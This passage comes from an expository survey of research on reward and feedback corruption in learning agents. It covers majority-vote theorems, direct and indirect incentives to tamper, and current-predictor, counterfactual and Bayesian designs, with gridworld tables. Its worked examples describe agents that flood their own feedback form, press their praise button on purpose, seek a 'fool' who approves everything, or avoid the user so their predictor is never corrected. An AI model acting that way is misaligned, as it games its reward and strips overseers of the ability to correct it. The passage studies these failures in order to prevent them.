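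where $c$ is a constant of about 42. The last term covers the small chance, at most $1/\sqrt t$, that UCRL2 fails and loses everything. Every term grows more slowly than $t$, so $B(t)/t$ goes to zero.

The Bayesian agent doesn't follow this policy, but by definition it minimizes expected regret under its prior, so its expected regret is also at most $B(t)$. If the prior gives the actual world probability $b$, that world contributes $b$ times its regret to the expectation, so the agent's regret there is at most $B(t)/b$.

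An agent with a bad prior can therefore still correct it. If the prior gives the actual world a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times larger, but the average regret still approaches zero. The argument fails only if the prior rules out the actual world altogether. As with the learning time, though, this could take far longer than any robot would last.

### Which correlations matter

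The theorem requires corruption to depend on where the agent is and to affect few vantage states. The judged state can be next to the vantage state or resemble it in every respect. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, explains that feedback about a different state can help "as long as s and s' aren't too correlated", but the theorem contains no such condition.

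The gloss is right about the case where the agent gets feedback about the kitchen only when it is in or near the kitchen. The kitchen's column then has few entries, so a vote is unreliable or impossible. But a vote can also fail when the column is full, if errors in the feedback from different states tend to occur together.

Suppose the robot can learn about the shower in three rooms, each of which has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and that corrupt rooms all give the same wrong answer. If the rooms fail independently, a majority is wrong when two or three of them are corrupt, which has a probability of

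$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028.$$

If one cause, such as a shared cable, makes all three rooms fail together, the majority is wrong with probability 0.1, the same as for a single room. If one draw decides all three rooms half the time and they fail independently the other half, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064. The table also gives the results for eleven rooms.

| How the rooms fail | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 11 wrong |
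|---|---:|---:|
| Independently | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| Sharing one draw half the time | 0.064 | 0.050 |
| All together | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Adding eight rooms nearly eliminates the error if failures are independent. But if, half the time, a single draw decides whether all the rooms fail, the error cannot fall below 0.05 however many rooms are added. Revisiting the same rooms would not help either, because corruption in this model is permanent.

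Each room has the same chance of failure in all three cases, so a designer who tested rooms one at a time would not see the difference. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing any $q$ states to fail together, even if an adversary picks them, but the designer must know that no more than $q$ will fail. If one leaking pipe can spoil the readings in two rooms, $q$ is at least 2 and the robot needs five vantage states.

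A fault that moves with the agent is worse because it can corrupt many states. Suppose the robot gets tape stuck over its camera and carries the tape through ten rooms. In the model, a state includes both the room and the condition of the camera, so there are twenty states, ten of them corrupt. If none is safe, the theorem requires more than twenty vantage states, but only twenty exist, so its condition cannot be met. Everitt and colleagues list two related cases as open questions: an agent that can change how its feedback becomes corrupt, and one that receives a false signal about which state it is in.

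### Demonstrations, stories and evaluations in a safe place

Several existing proposals for teaching agents what people want provide decoupled feedback. Everitt and colleagues compare three of them by the vantage states each one offers.

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a person and an agent act in the same world and pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent infers it from what the person does. If the person goes from the hall to the kitchen when they could have gone to the bedroom, the kitchen probably leads to something at least as good. The agent thus learns about the relative value of states within a few steps of the hall, and little about the rest of the house. As a result, many columns may have too few readings for a vote. The agent can also misread an action, or the person may reliably make bad choices in some situation.

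Stories reach much further, because an agent that learns values from novels, news reports or fairy tales can hear about almost any state while in almost any other. $V(s')$ can therefore easily contain more than $2q$ states. Stories can still be corrupted. Everitt and colleagues imagine a state where the agent hears only tales of its own greatness, but readings from other states would outvote the reading from that one.

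In the remaining proposal, people occasionally give the agent a careful evaluation of some situation. If they do so while the agent is back in the lab, over a channel that engineers have secured, the first condition of the theorem applies and one evaluation of each state is enough.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and safe evaluations can solve the problem of faulty sensors under reasonably realistic assumptions, while demonstrations are a borderline case. The safer methods tend to be harder to build. Ordinary reward learners are the easiest, and CIRL agents are often easier than agents that learn from stories or careful evaluations.

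The case for stories also depends on a large simplification, because the model treats a story as a correct or incorrect reward value for a particular state. A real agent would have to work out which states a fairy tale describes and how good its author thought they were. It might make the same mistake wherever it heard the tale, and its many vantage states would then share a single source of error. The argument for decoupled feedback had no experimental support in 2017, since Everitt and colleagues' experiments did not include it.

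They expect agents that combine several sources of information to be the safest. Children learn this way, from pleasure and pain, watching other people, stories and their parents' judgements. A robot that has found the short circuit in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be showering. It could also observe that people never put robots in the shower.

### An agent misled by a person's actions

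Researchers disagreed about whether CIRL agents were vulnerable to corruption. Some argued that such an agent treats its observations only as evidence about the reward, so it has no incentive to corrupt them. Others replied that the agent, like an ordinary learner, sees only the output of a process that depends on the reward. Everitt and colleagues constructed a case where the agent has no incentive to deceive itself but still ends up in the wrong state.

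Here is their example in domestic form. A robot can go to the kitchen, go to the bathroom, or let a person decide. In the kitchen, letting the person decide has no effect and the robot stays where it is. In the bathroom, the person presses a "kitchen" button or a "stay" button, but neither may be fully reliable. The robot considers two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | "Kitchen" button moves the robot to the kitchen | "Stay" button moves the robot to the kitchen | Robot's view of the buttons in the bathroom |
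|---|---:|---:|---|
| The person prefers the kitchen | 50% | 0% | Corrupt |
| The person prefers the bathroom | 100% | 50% | Correct |

Under the first hypothesis, the person presses "kitchen" every time, but the robot always sees "stay", and half the time it then moves to the kitchen. Under the second hypothesis, the person presses "stay", the robot sees this correctly, and it also moves to the kitchen half the time. Both hypotheses predict the same observations.

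The robot therefore learns nothing from more experience. If it starts out 80% confident that its view of the buttons is correct, it will still be 80% confident after a thousand presses. It concludes that the person probably prefers the bathroom, so it goes there and stays, which makes its regret as high as possible.

The observation graph shows why. Nothing the person does in the kitchen affects where the robot goes, so the kitchen gives no evidence about which room the person prefers. All the evidence comes from the bathroom, where the robot's perception is faulty. If the person's button in the kitchen could send the robot to the bathroom, the robot would correctly see the person choose to stay in the kitchen, and it could tell the two hypotheses apart.

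This counterexample refutes the claim that treating observations as evidence is enough to protect an agent. It is weaker evidence of how often CIRL agents would fail in practice. Everitt and colleagues suggest that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary learners, because the counterexample is much more elaborate than the shower that fools an ordinary learner. They also drew the observation graph by judgement and left open how to derive one for CIRL in general.

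### When every rater makes the same mistake

A corrupt vantage state spoils one row in the table of readings, and good rows can outvote it. A bias that all raters share spoils a whole column, so every row has the same error and voting can't correct it. Suppose the robot has swept dust under the living room rug, where no rater can see it. Everyone who judges the living room sees a clean floor and gives it a 1. The true reward is 0, but the robot hears 1 for the living room whichever room it is in.

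By definition, one wrong reading makes a vantage state corrupt, so this single column makes all of them corrupt. With ten vantage states, $q$ is 10, and the theorem requires more than twenty. The lab doesn't help either, because a state is safe in the theorem's sense only if the judgements themselves are right. Secure wiring protects the evaluation on its way to the robot, but the evaluator still cannot see under the rug.

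The robot hand that only appeared to hold an object produces a bad column of this kind. The camera angle was part of the clip, so evaluators would have made the same mistake wherever the robot was when they watched the clip. Decoupling in the 2017 sense separates the agent's location from the state being judged, but it does not give evaluators better information about that state.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They consider their assumption natural for faulty sensors, where the error depends on the agent's current state, but say that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need a different analysis. Combining sources may help somewhat. If evaluators overlook the dust but the person who lives in the flat keeps lifting the rug to sweep, the demonstrations contradict the evaluations, and the robot has a reason to doubt the evaluations. But it still has to decide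 which source to believe, and it cannot do so by counting vantage states. When no such check is available, Everitt and colleagues fall back on quantilisation, which works the same way whatever causes the corruption.

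## 2018: two incentives to corrupt feedback, and what decoupled data does about each

In the 2017 theorems, corruption is a fixed feature of the world. Some states give false readings, and the agent can at best learn to discount them. A more capable agent could exploit them by predicting how its reward predictor will respond to new feedback, then planning to supply feedback that raises its future rewards. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter separate agents that corrupt feedback to mislead the predictor from agents that corrupt it for some other reason. Decoupled feedback is a much weaker defence against deliberate plans to corrupt feedback than against accidental corruption.

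One of their examples is AIgov, an AI that fills in its own feedback form. It manages the water, electricity, traffic and public funding of an imaginary city, AItopia. Residents tell it what they want through a web form, instead of writing to the local newspaper or waiting four years for an election. While experimenting with a better version of the form, AIgov discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. Soon it approves all of its own actions, including the submission of these approvals. Each round of approval trains the predictor to rate the next round more highly. The residents' wishes count for less and less, and they can't object because their objections go through the same form.

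### Direct and indirect incentives

An agent has a *direct incentive* to corrupt feedback if it prefers a corrupting policy because the false feedback will make the predictor give higher rewards. If it prefers such a policy for any other reason, it has an *indirect incentive*. An agent can have both incentives at once.

In *Block 3*, a set of tutorial slides, Everitt (2018) illustrates a direct incentive with an agent whose predictor learns from paid online raters. The agent realises that it can register as a rater, and it uses the account to train the predictor to give higher rewards. For an indirect incentive, Everitt imagines a person who meets a group of people convinced that he is the Messiah reborn. He enjoys feeling so important and keeps going back, and the more time he spends with them, the more his values change, although he never planned to change them.

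To define a direct incentive precisely, Everitt and Hutter compare two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. In every world the agent considers possible, and whatever the true reward is, the two policies must produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities. They differ only in the feedback that reaches the predictor. Write $h$ for everything that has happened so far and $V^{\pi}(h)$ for the total reward the agent expects from policy $\pi$. The agent has a direct incentive if some such pair of policies satisfies

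$$V^{\pi}(h) \neq V^{\pi'}(h).$$

In AItopia, one policy might pass a budget and submit a thousand approvals of it. A second policy would pass the same budget and see the same screens, but the approvals would never reach the predictor. If AIgov expects more reward from the first policy, only the feedback can explain the difference.

Real agents rarely face such a choice, because their actions determine what feedback arrives. The formal model therefore lets the agent choose its action and the feedback's corruption function separately. Everitt and Hutter admit that this is somewhat contrived, since an agent with honest feedback would usually know more and so act differently. The definition is also broader than its name suggests, as the $\neq$ sign covers an agent that avoids false feedback because it would lower the reward.

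Everitt's slides use a simpler test that needs only the corrupting policy. The test calculates the policy's expected reward twice, first with the agent's actual beliefs and then with beliefs altered so that the policy leaves the feedback intact. If the agent expects more reward when the feedback is corrupt, the incentive is direct. If the two values are equal, the agent has some other reason to choose the policy, and the incentive is indirect.

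Both tests depend on where the designer draws the line between acting and corrupting. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, worries that guarantees from this sort of analysis depend a lot on how one models the situation. He asks whether a person who wakes up refreshed and thinks better has a changed policy, or the same policy with tiredness as an input. Similarly, if AIgov talked a resident into liking its budget, a designer could model that as an action, as corruption of the resident's feedback, or as both.

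### Honest, decoupled feedback can leave a direct incentive

Everitt and Hutter prove that a naive predictor can create a direct incentive. Their predictor is a table in which people enter rewards for particular courses of events. To predict a reward, it looks up the latest entry for that course of events, or returns the average of the whole table if there is no entry.

Suppose every true reward is below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that leaves the table alone gets less than 0.5 per step on average, while an agent that corrupts it by repeatedly adding an entry of 1 for whatever has just happened gets 1. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the first agent's total is less than 5 and the second's is 10. The actions and observations are the same in both cases, so the incentive to corrupt the table is direct.

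The people in this example give honest feedback without mistakes, and their entries can describe situations far from the agent's own, so the feedback can be decoupled to any degree. The agent still gains by corrupting it because the predictor accepts whatever it received last.

### How an accident repeats itself

An indirect incentive requires much less of the agent. In the later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues mention a robot whose user trains the predictor by pressing a button on the robot's head. The robot finds that it can press the button by banging its head against a wall. Suppose it first presses the button by accident, when it drives under a low shelf while sweeping. The predictor records praise for driving under the shelf, so the robot drives there again and the shelf presses the button again, even if the robot doesn't know that the button exists.

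Suppose the predictor predicts a reward of 0.5 for sweeping and also starts from 0.5 for anything unfamiliar. Each new piece of feedback moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the value of that feedback. One bump raises the estimate for the shelf to 0.55, which is already higher than the estimate for sweeping. The next two bumps raise it to 0.595 and 0.636, and further bumps move it towards 1.

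Everitt and Hutter consider indirect incentives dangerous mainly when they reinforce themselves like this. If the false feedback does not encourage more of the same behaviour, the agent will eventually do something else. The feedback channel will then work again, and people can use it to correct the predictor.

Decoupled feedback can break the loop. Suppose that while the robot was elsewhere, the user repeatedly said that driving under the shelf is worth nothing, until the estimate was close to 0. One bump now raises it only to 0.1, and the robot goes back to sweeping. Seven bumps in a row would be needed to raise the estimate above 0.5.

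In a similar example with the table predictor, Everitt and Hutter add that people may also have to give low ratings to what the agent might do after the accident, and high ratings to many alternatives. But however many warnings the table contains, one can always define an action that overwrites enough of them to start the loop. So no fixed amount of feedback is enough unless something limits how much a single action can overwrite, much as the learnability theorem requires a limit on the number of corrupt states.

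### What a predictor can do with feedback about other situations

A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for seeing no dirt might switch off its cameras and the sensors that receive feedback. It would then see no dirt and receive no feedback. Feedback about its current situation would come too late, but people can say beforehand that switching off the sensors is bad, so the predictor can give that action a low reward before the robot tries it.

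A predictor can also withhold reward from a situation that only looks good. If the kitchen seems spotless, the predictor could hold back the full reward until feedback from other, trusted situations confirms that it is clean, for instance after engineers have inspected the robot. The robot would then gain very little by fooling a camera for an afternoon. Cross-checking between vantage states also helps, because a single corrupt setup is no longer enough to mislead the predictor.

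The kind of feedback determines which of these defences are available. When people compare clips of past behaviour, the predictor learns only about things that have already happened, so it can use the comparisons as confirmation but not as advance warning. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person's actions give information about the future states they lead to. Stories can describe past, present and future situations, so they allow the widest checks.

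Everitt concludes in his slides that all of these methods make an indirect incentive unlikely. The report, finished less than three weeks earlier, is more cautious and cites the 2017 counterexample in which a robot misreads a person's button presses forever. Caution seems justified, because neither work measures how often such loops occur. Clips of the agent's recent behaviour are also only slightly decoupled from its current situation. If the robot has spent all day under the shelf, most of the new clips will show the shelf.

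### When a campaign of false feedback pays

Everitt and Hutter say that decoupled feedback should ideally create a local optimum without corruption. If every known way of corrupting the feedback has a low predicted reward, any small step towards corruption lowers the reward the agent predicts, so it stays where it is. An agent that learns from a bare reward signal almost never has such an optimum, because its reward can rise as soon as it finds a way to corrupt the signal.

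But an agent that plans far enough ahead may still get more reward by corrupting its feedback. Everitt's slides sketch this as a curve that depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The curve dips at first because the predictor assigns low reward to corruption, then climbs as the false data begin to change the predictor.

The robot with the button can illustrate this. Warnings have brought the estimate for the shelf down to 0, so a robot that looks only one step ahead keeps sweeping. Now suppose it considers driving under the shelf at every step. It would earn 0, then 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, as each bump trains the predictor. Over $T$ steps the total is

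$$T-\frac{1-0.9^{T}}{0.1},$$

compared with $0.5\,T$ for sweeping. After 16 steps the shelf is still slightly behind, with 7.85 against 8. After 17 steps it is ahead, with 8.67 against 8.5. A robot that plans 17 or more steps ahead will therefore start bumping into the shelf on purpose, despite the warnings.

This assumes that the user gives no feedback in the meantime. If the user keeps objecting, the false praise has to outnumber the objections. That might be difficult for a robot under a shelf, but AIgov could submit its form any number of times.

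Everitt and Hutter do not test any predictor in this way, but they find it plausible that a long and systematic enough campaign would mislead many practical ones. The arithmetic supports this for any predictor that treats each new piece of feedback as equally credible. A predictor that had learned to discount praise from under the shelf would take much longer to mislead.

### The cost of a slower predictor

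Slowing the predictor's learning makes such campaigns less attractive, but it also slows the predictor's response to honest corrections. The table compares the predictor above with one that moves only a hundredth of the way towards each new piece of feedback. The last column gives the number of honest ratings of 0 needed to bring a mistaken estimate of 1 below 0.5.

| Movement towards each new rating | Steps until the campaign pays | Honest ratings needed to correct the mistake |
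|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 17 | 7 |
| 1% | 160 | 69 |

With the slower predictor, a robot that plans 100 steps ahead would leave the button alone. But if it found a new way to fool its camera, people would have to object 69 times instead of 7. Everitt and Hutter warn about slow learning for this reason. In their designs, people's feedback is an important defence against agents that deceive their own sensors, and it works only if the predictor adapts faster than the agent finds new ways to deceive them.

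Designers could instead make the agent more short-sighted. A robot that looks ten steps ahead has no incentive to run a campaign that benefits it only after 17. But it also can't plan anything else that takes longer than ten steps. That limit might be acceptable in a vacuum cleaner, but not in an AI that has to fund schools.

### Could rich enough feedback be sufficient?

Everitt and Hutter write that sufficiently decoupled feedback and a powerful predictor can, in principle, prevent every kind of incentive to corrupt feedback, provided there is also protection against the agent's incentive to overwrite the predictor. This seems hard to reconcile with their conclusion that decoupled feedback may not be enough on its own, and that the direct incentive looks especially difficult to address.

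The protection against overwriting is necessary because an agent that has hacked its reward never receives the low reward that the predictor learned from people's warnings. If rewards cannot exceed 1, an agent that maximises its reward signal can do no better than receive 1 at every step, whether it earns that reward or hacks the signal.

Even with that protection, the more optimistic claim holds only if the predictor gives low reward to every policy that corrupts feedback. If the agent plans ahead, the predictor must continue to do so after the false feedback has arrived. An agent facing such a predictor would gain nothing from corruption, but the predictor is difficult to build. To resist AIgov, it would have to treat AIgov's own submissions as worthless however many there were, which requires both decoupled feedback and a good way of assessing sources. The cautious claim is more useful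 to designers.

An example from the paper on reward tampering shows what happens without such judgement. An agent can carry rocks and diamonds to a goal area, and each kind of object is worth either 1 or −1 to the user. The agent can ask an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who says every object is good. The predictor treats either answer as correct. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. If the agent asks the expert, it delivers only what is good, and its predicted and true rewards both average 1. If it asks the fool, it delivers both objects and gets a predicted reward of 2, but the true reward averages 0.

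The feedback here is decoupled, since both people talk about the goal area while the agent is somewhere else. The agent goes to the fool anyway, because it chooses where its feedback comes from. The learnability theorem guarantees only that some policy would discover the true rewards, and a direct incentive gives the agent a reason not to follow it. A majority vote would expose the fool if there were a second expert and the predictor withheld all reward until the agent had asked all three people.

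### How rich the feedback must be

Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich decoupled feedback has to be to remove either incentive, and even how to measure its richness. The learnability theorem gives a sufficient number of vantage states, but it assumes the agent receives feedback about every state. A city can get into far more situations than its residents will ever comment on, so a real predictor has to generalise.

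A reader raised this problem under the post in which Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) awarded an earlier draft of the report the $5,000 first prize in an AI alignment competition. The reader liked decoupled data but doubted that it addressed the underlying difficulty of predicting rewards in novel situations. An agent might know everything about people's preferences in ordinary circumstances, and have heard stories about some unusual ones, but still go wrong in a situation that nobody had mentioned. The objection is strong because a planning agent is especially likely to find such situations. Although people can warn AIgov about filling in the form, it may find another trick that none of them has thought of.

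The June 2018 version did not resolve this and was partly unfinished. In its discussion of decoupled data, a sentence about the ways such data can fail breaks off before naming any. Everitt and Hutter later added a first-page note that their 2019 paper on reward tampering supersedes the report. That paper retells the story of AItopia and calls the problem feedback tampering. It still describes decoupling as essential against some types of corruption but looks for the main solution in how the agent uses its predictor when it plans.

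## 2018 to 2021: agents with nothing to gain from corrupting their feedback

AIgov fills in its own feedback form because, when it compares plans, it counts the rewards that false approvals will bring. In the 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter propose several agent designs that remove this direct incentive by scoring plans so that false feedback adds nothing to the score. These designs still need decoupled feedback, because an agent with no reason to corrupt its feedback can do so by accident, or can learn from feedback that was wrong to begin with.

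### Scoring imagined futures with the current predictor

The designs share a defence against overwriting the reward predictor. The household robot could install an update that replaces its predictor with one that always returns 1. Suppose its present predictor gives 0.8 per step for a clean flat and 0.1 for a dirty one. A robot that maximises the rewards it will receive installs the update and then does nothing, because this earns 1 per step and cleaning earns 0.8.

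The remedy is to have the robot imagine the consequences of each plan and score them with its current predictor. If it imagines installing the update, it foresees a dirty flat, which the current predictor scores at 0.1. It ignores the rewards that the new predictor would issue, so it cleans. In the later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation* and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

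The method needs an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world. Many common algorithms have no such model and only learn which actions have led to high rewards.

### Three ways to treat future feedback

When the robot simulates a future, it can also simulate the feedback it would receive. The simulation may include the user objecting, or a low shelf pressing the praise button on the robot's head. The designer has to decide whether to train the predictor on this simulated feedback before the predictor scores the plan.

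Write $h_{1:k}$ for all actions and observations up to the end of the plan at step $k$, $d_{<t}$ for the feedback received before the present step $t$, and $d_{t:k}$ for the feedback the agent imagines receiving from now on. $RP_t(h\mid d)$ is the reward that the current predictor program gives to $h$ after training on $d$. The *stationary reward function* leaves out future feedback:

$$R^{\text{stat}}_t = RP_t\big(h_{1:k}\mid d_{<t}\big).$$

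The *dynamic reward function* includes it:

$$R^{\text{dyn}}_t = RP_t\big(h_{1:k}\mid d_{<t},\,d_{t:k}\big).$$

The *counterfactual reward function* uses the feedback $\tilde d$ that the agent would have received if it had followed some fixed default policy from the start:

$$R^{\text{count}}_t = \sum_{\tilde d_{1:k}} P\big(\tilde d_{1:k}\mid \pi_{\text{default}}\big)\,RP_t\big(h_{1:k}\mid \tilde d_{1:k}\big).$$

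Here $P$ is the agent's own estimate, based on everything it has learned about the world. All three functions use the current program, so the agent gains nothing by overwriting it. They differ only in the feedback that trains the program.

The robot with the button shows the difference. Warnings have lowered its predicted reward for driving under the shelf to 0, while sweeping earns 0.5. Each accidental press moves its prediction for driving under the shelf a tenth of the way towards 1. The robot plans 20 steps ahead. Under the default policy, it would have stood in the hall, where nothing presses the button, and the user would have given the same warnings.

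| Reward function | Score for 20 steps of sweeping | Score for 20 steps under the shelf |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stationary | 10 | 0 |
| Dynamic | 10 | 11.2 |
| Counterfactual | 10 | 0 |

Only the dynamic function makes it worthwhile for the agent to press the button on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that the other two give it no direct incentive to corrupt feedback, although for the stationary function this holds only if the agent plans as though its own behaviour will never change.

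The stationary function has several drawbacks. The agent keeps changing its goal as feedback arrives, so it may start plans and never finish them. Everitt and Hutter compare it to a person who keeps booking dentist appointments and cancels each one at the last moment. The agent also ignores what it has inferred about people. If it has inferred that they disapprove of stealing but the predictor has not yet learned this, it will steal until somebody corrects the predictor. It also has no incentive to learn more about what people want. Enough accidental presses of the button can still send the robot back under the shelf, so decoupled feedback is still needed to prevent that loop.

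With the dynamic function, the agent drops the plan to steal because it foresees the objections. It can also stick to its plans, since they already allow for what the predictor will learn. But the dynamic function also gives the agent an incentive to run a campaign of false feedback. Decoupled feedback can reduce what the agent gains from such a campaign but can't rule it out.

The counterfactual function keeps the goal stable and removes that incentive, even if the predictor is simple. But it depends heavily on decoupled feedback. A robot that would have stood in the hall all day can learn about the kitchen only from what people would have said about the kitchen while it stood there. It can't ask questions to fill gaps, because the answers count only as evidence of what people would have said anyway.

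### Why a Bayesian agent cannot plan to change its mind

Another way to keep the benefits of the dynamic function is to make the predictor part of the agent's own beliefs. Everitt and Hutter's *integrated Bayesian agent* has a single probability distribution that covers how the world works, how people give feedback and what the true reward $\dot R$ is. It scores a future by averaging over the reward functions it still considers possible:

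$$RP(h_{1:k}\mid d_{1:k})=\sum_{\dot R}P(\dot R\mid h_{1:k},d_{1:k})\,\dot R(h_{1:k}).$$

Such an agent cannot expect to move its beliefs in a direction of its choosing. Whatever policy $\pi$ it considers, the belief it expects to hold afterwards, averaged over the feedback it might receive, equals the belief it holds now:

$$\sum_{d}P(d\mid\pi)\,P(\dot R\mid d,\pi)=P(\dot R).$$

In the earlier example, an agent can ask an expert or a fool about a rock and a diamond, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. The expert always answers correctly, and the fool calls everything good. If the agent asks the expert about the rock, its belief that the rock is good is equally likely to move from 0.5 to 1 or to 0, so the average stays at 0.5. If it asks the fool, it knows the answer in advance and learns nothing. An object of unknown value is worth 0 on average, so a visit to the fool is worth 0. A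 visit to the expert is worth 1, because the agent can then deliver only the good objects. The Bayesian agent therefore goes to the expert, whereas the naive predictor gave the fool twice the expert's value.

This agent can still prefer corrupted situations by mistake. If its only feedback is a number for its current state, it may be unable to tell a state with a broken sensor from a truly good one, as the 2017 theorems showed. Everitt and Hutter therefore call decoupled feedback essential here too, but leave open how much of it an agent with given prior beliefs would need.

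### A corruption test for separate predictors

Full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation, and engineers like to build systems from separate modules. A test from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) can give a separate predictor some of the same protection. In the paper's example, deciding to look inside a fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. If you expect to become more certain that there is milk just by choosing to look, you may be about to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

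The 2018 version applies this to whole plans. Let $\hat P$ be the predictor's beliefs about the true reward and $P$ the agent's forecasts. Leaving out the actions and observations, the agent may follow policy $\pi$ only if, for every possible true reward function,

$$\hat P(\dot R\mid d_{<t})=\sum_{d_{t:k}}P(d_{t:k}\mid\pi)\,\hat P(\dot R\mid d_{<t},d_{t:k}).$$

The left side is the predictor's current belief, and the right side is the belief the agent expects the predictor to have later. An integrated Bayesian agent automatically satisfies this condition because its $P$ and $\hat P$ are the same.

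In a chess example from 2016, the agent thinks it two-thirds likely that a lost game is worth −1 and one-third likely that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor to show 1. A predictor that trusts the sensor then becomes certain that losing is good, so this plan scores 1 and beats the neutral position. The test rejects it, because the belief that losing is good would predictably rise from one third to 1. If the agent leaves the sensor alone, losing scores

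$$\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13,$$

and the agent prefers the neutral position. The designer never had to list the ways of tampering with a sensor.

A small experiment in the same work gave agents 20 states and ten candidate reward functions. An ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor falsely showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the test left only states with an accurate sensor to choose from.

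The test also has a serious weakness in that it can rule out legitimate ways of learning. Suppose the agent already knows that the user will say diamonds are good, but the predictor still gives this a probability of 50%. Visiting the user would predictably raise that probability to 100%, so the visit fails the test. Everitt and Hutter warn that if the agent can forecast everything the predictor will learn, perhaps no policy will pass. They suggest comparing the expected belief with the one expected under a default policy, which helps somewhat but requires the designer to choose that policy.

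### What the causal diagrams assume

In 2019, Everitt and Hutter analysed these designs with *causal influence diagrams*, and in 2021 they revised the work with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. The arrows in such a diagram show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward it optimises. A chain does not guarantee such a reason, because the effect along an arrow can be zero.

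An ordinary agent can affect tomorrow's reward by changing tomorrow's predictor. Scoring futures with the current predictor removes that causal path, but a longer one remains. Tomorrow's predictor affects what the agent does tomorrow, which affects the state of the world, which today's predictor scores. An agent that takes this into account therefore has a reason to keep its predictor exactly as it is and to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time inconsistency, the change of goal between one step and the next. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though all its later actions will follow the current predictor. This removes the longer path too, so the agent has no reason to resist or seek corrections.

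The missing arrows represent assumptions about the world that can be false. One assumption is that the predictor is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the predictor, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Another assumption is that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on which predictor is installed. For TI-considering agents, the predictor must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to see how the user reacts. Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions will often hold only in part, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

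The analysis treats false input to the predictor as a separate problem. An agent that sticks pictures of diamonds to its camera fools even its current predictor. One proposed solution is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. Those beliefs need not change when the agent knows it is looking at a picture, but the predictor has to interpret them correctly.

### Rocks and diamonds

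The paper tests the designs in a small gridworld where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, so each diamond in the area is truly worth 1 per step and each rock −1. The predictor starts with these values swapped. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both values. Two other tiles let the agent flip the values itself. The user stands in the agent's path, but the agent can walk around the user.

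| Design | What the agent does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the rewards received | Sets both values to 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current predictor, TI-considering | Avoids the user and the two value tiles | Rocks |
| Current predictor, TI-ignoring | Walks past the user, who corrects the predictor | Diamonds |
| Integrated Bayesian | Goes to the user as soon as possible to learn what is good | Diamonds |
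| Counterfactual | Works out what the user would have taught it under the default policy | Diamonds |

When the goal area holds one rock and one diamond, the first agent receives a reward of 2 per step, while the true reward is 0. The TI-considering agent never tampers with the values, but it never stops delivering rocks because it prevents a mistaken predictor from being corrected.

The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because the map puts the user in its way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to make a detour and would deliver rocks. The Bayesian agent would make the detour, as long as it knew that it could trust the user.

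The counterfactual agent's behavior depends on the default policy. Everitt and colleagues choose a policy of going to the user and staying there, and they assume that the agent has already learned how the user corrects the predictor. If the default policy were to stand still, the user would never have corrected anything, and the agent would collect rocks.

The paper does not run the corruption test in this gridworld. If the predictor were unsure which objects are good, the test would keep the agent off the value tiles, because flipping a value shifts the predictor's beliefs predictably. The test would let the agent visit the user only if the agent could not guess what the user was going to say.

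### Learning that the agent cannot influence

The Bayesian and counterfactual designs have a property that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call *uninfluenceable* learning. It means that the correct reward function is a fact about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there must be a fixed rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$ in each possible environment $\mu$. What the agent concludes from its history $h$ is then this rule averaged over the environments it still considers possible:

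$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. In the gridworld version, money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step costs 0.1. The father is nearer than the mother. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one.

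| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | True reward of counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father, follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
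| The parents agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father, follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because her advice counts only once she has given it. In the second, the agent avoids asking, because an honest answer would change its goal from being half about banking to being only about becoming a doctor, and the money would then be worthless to it.

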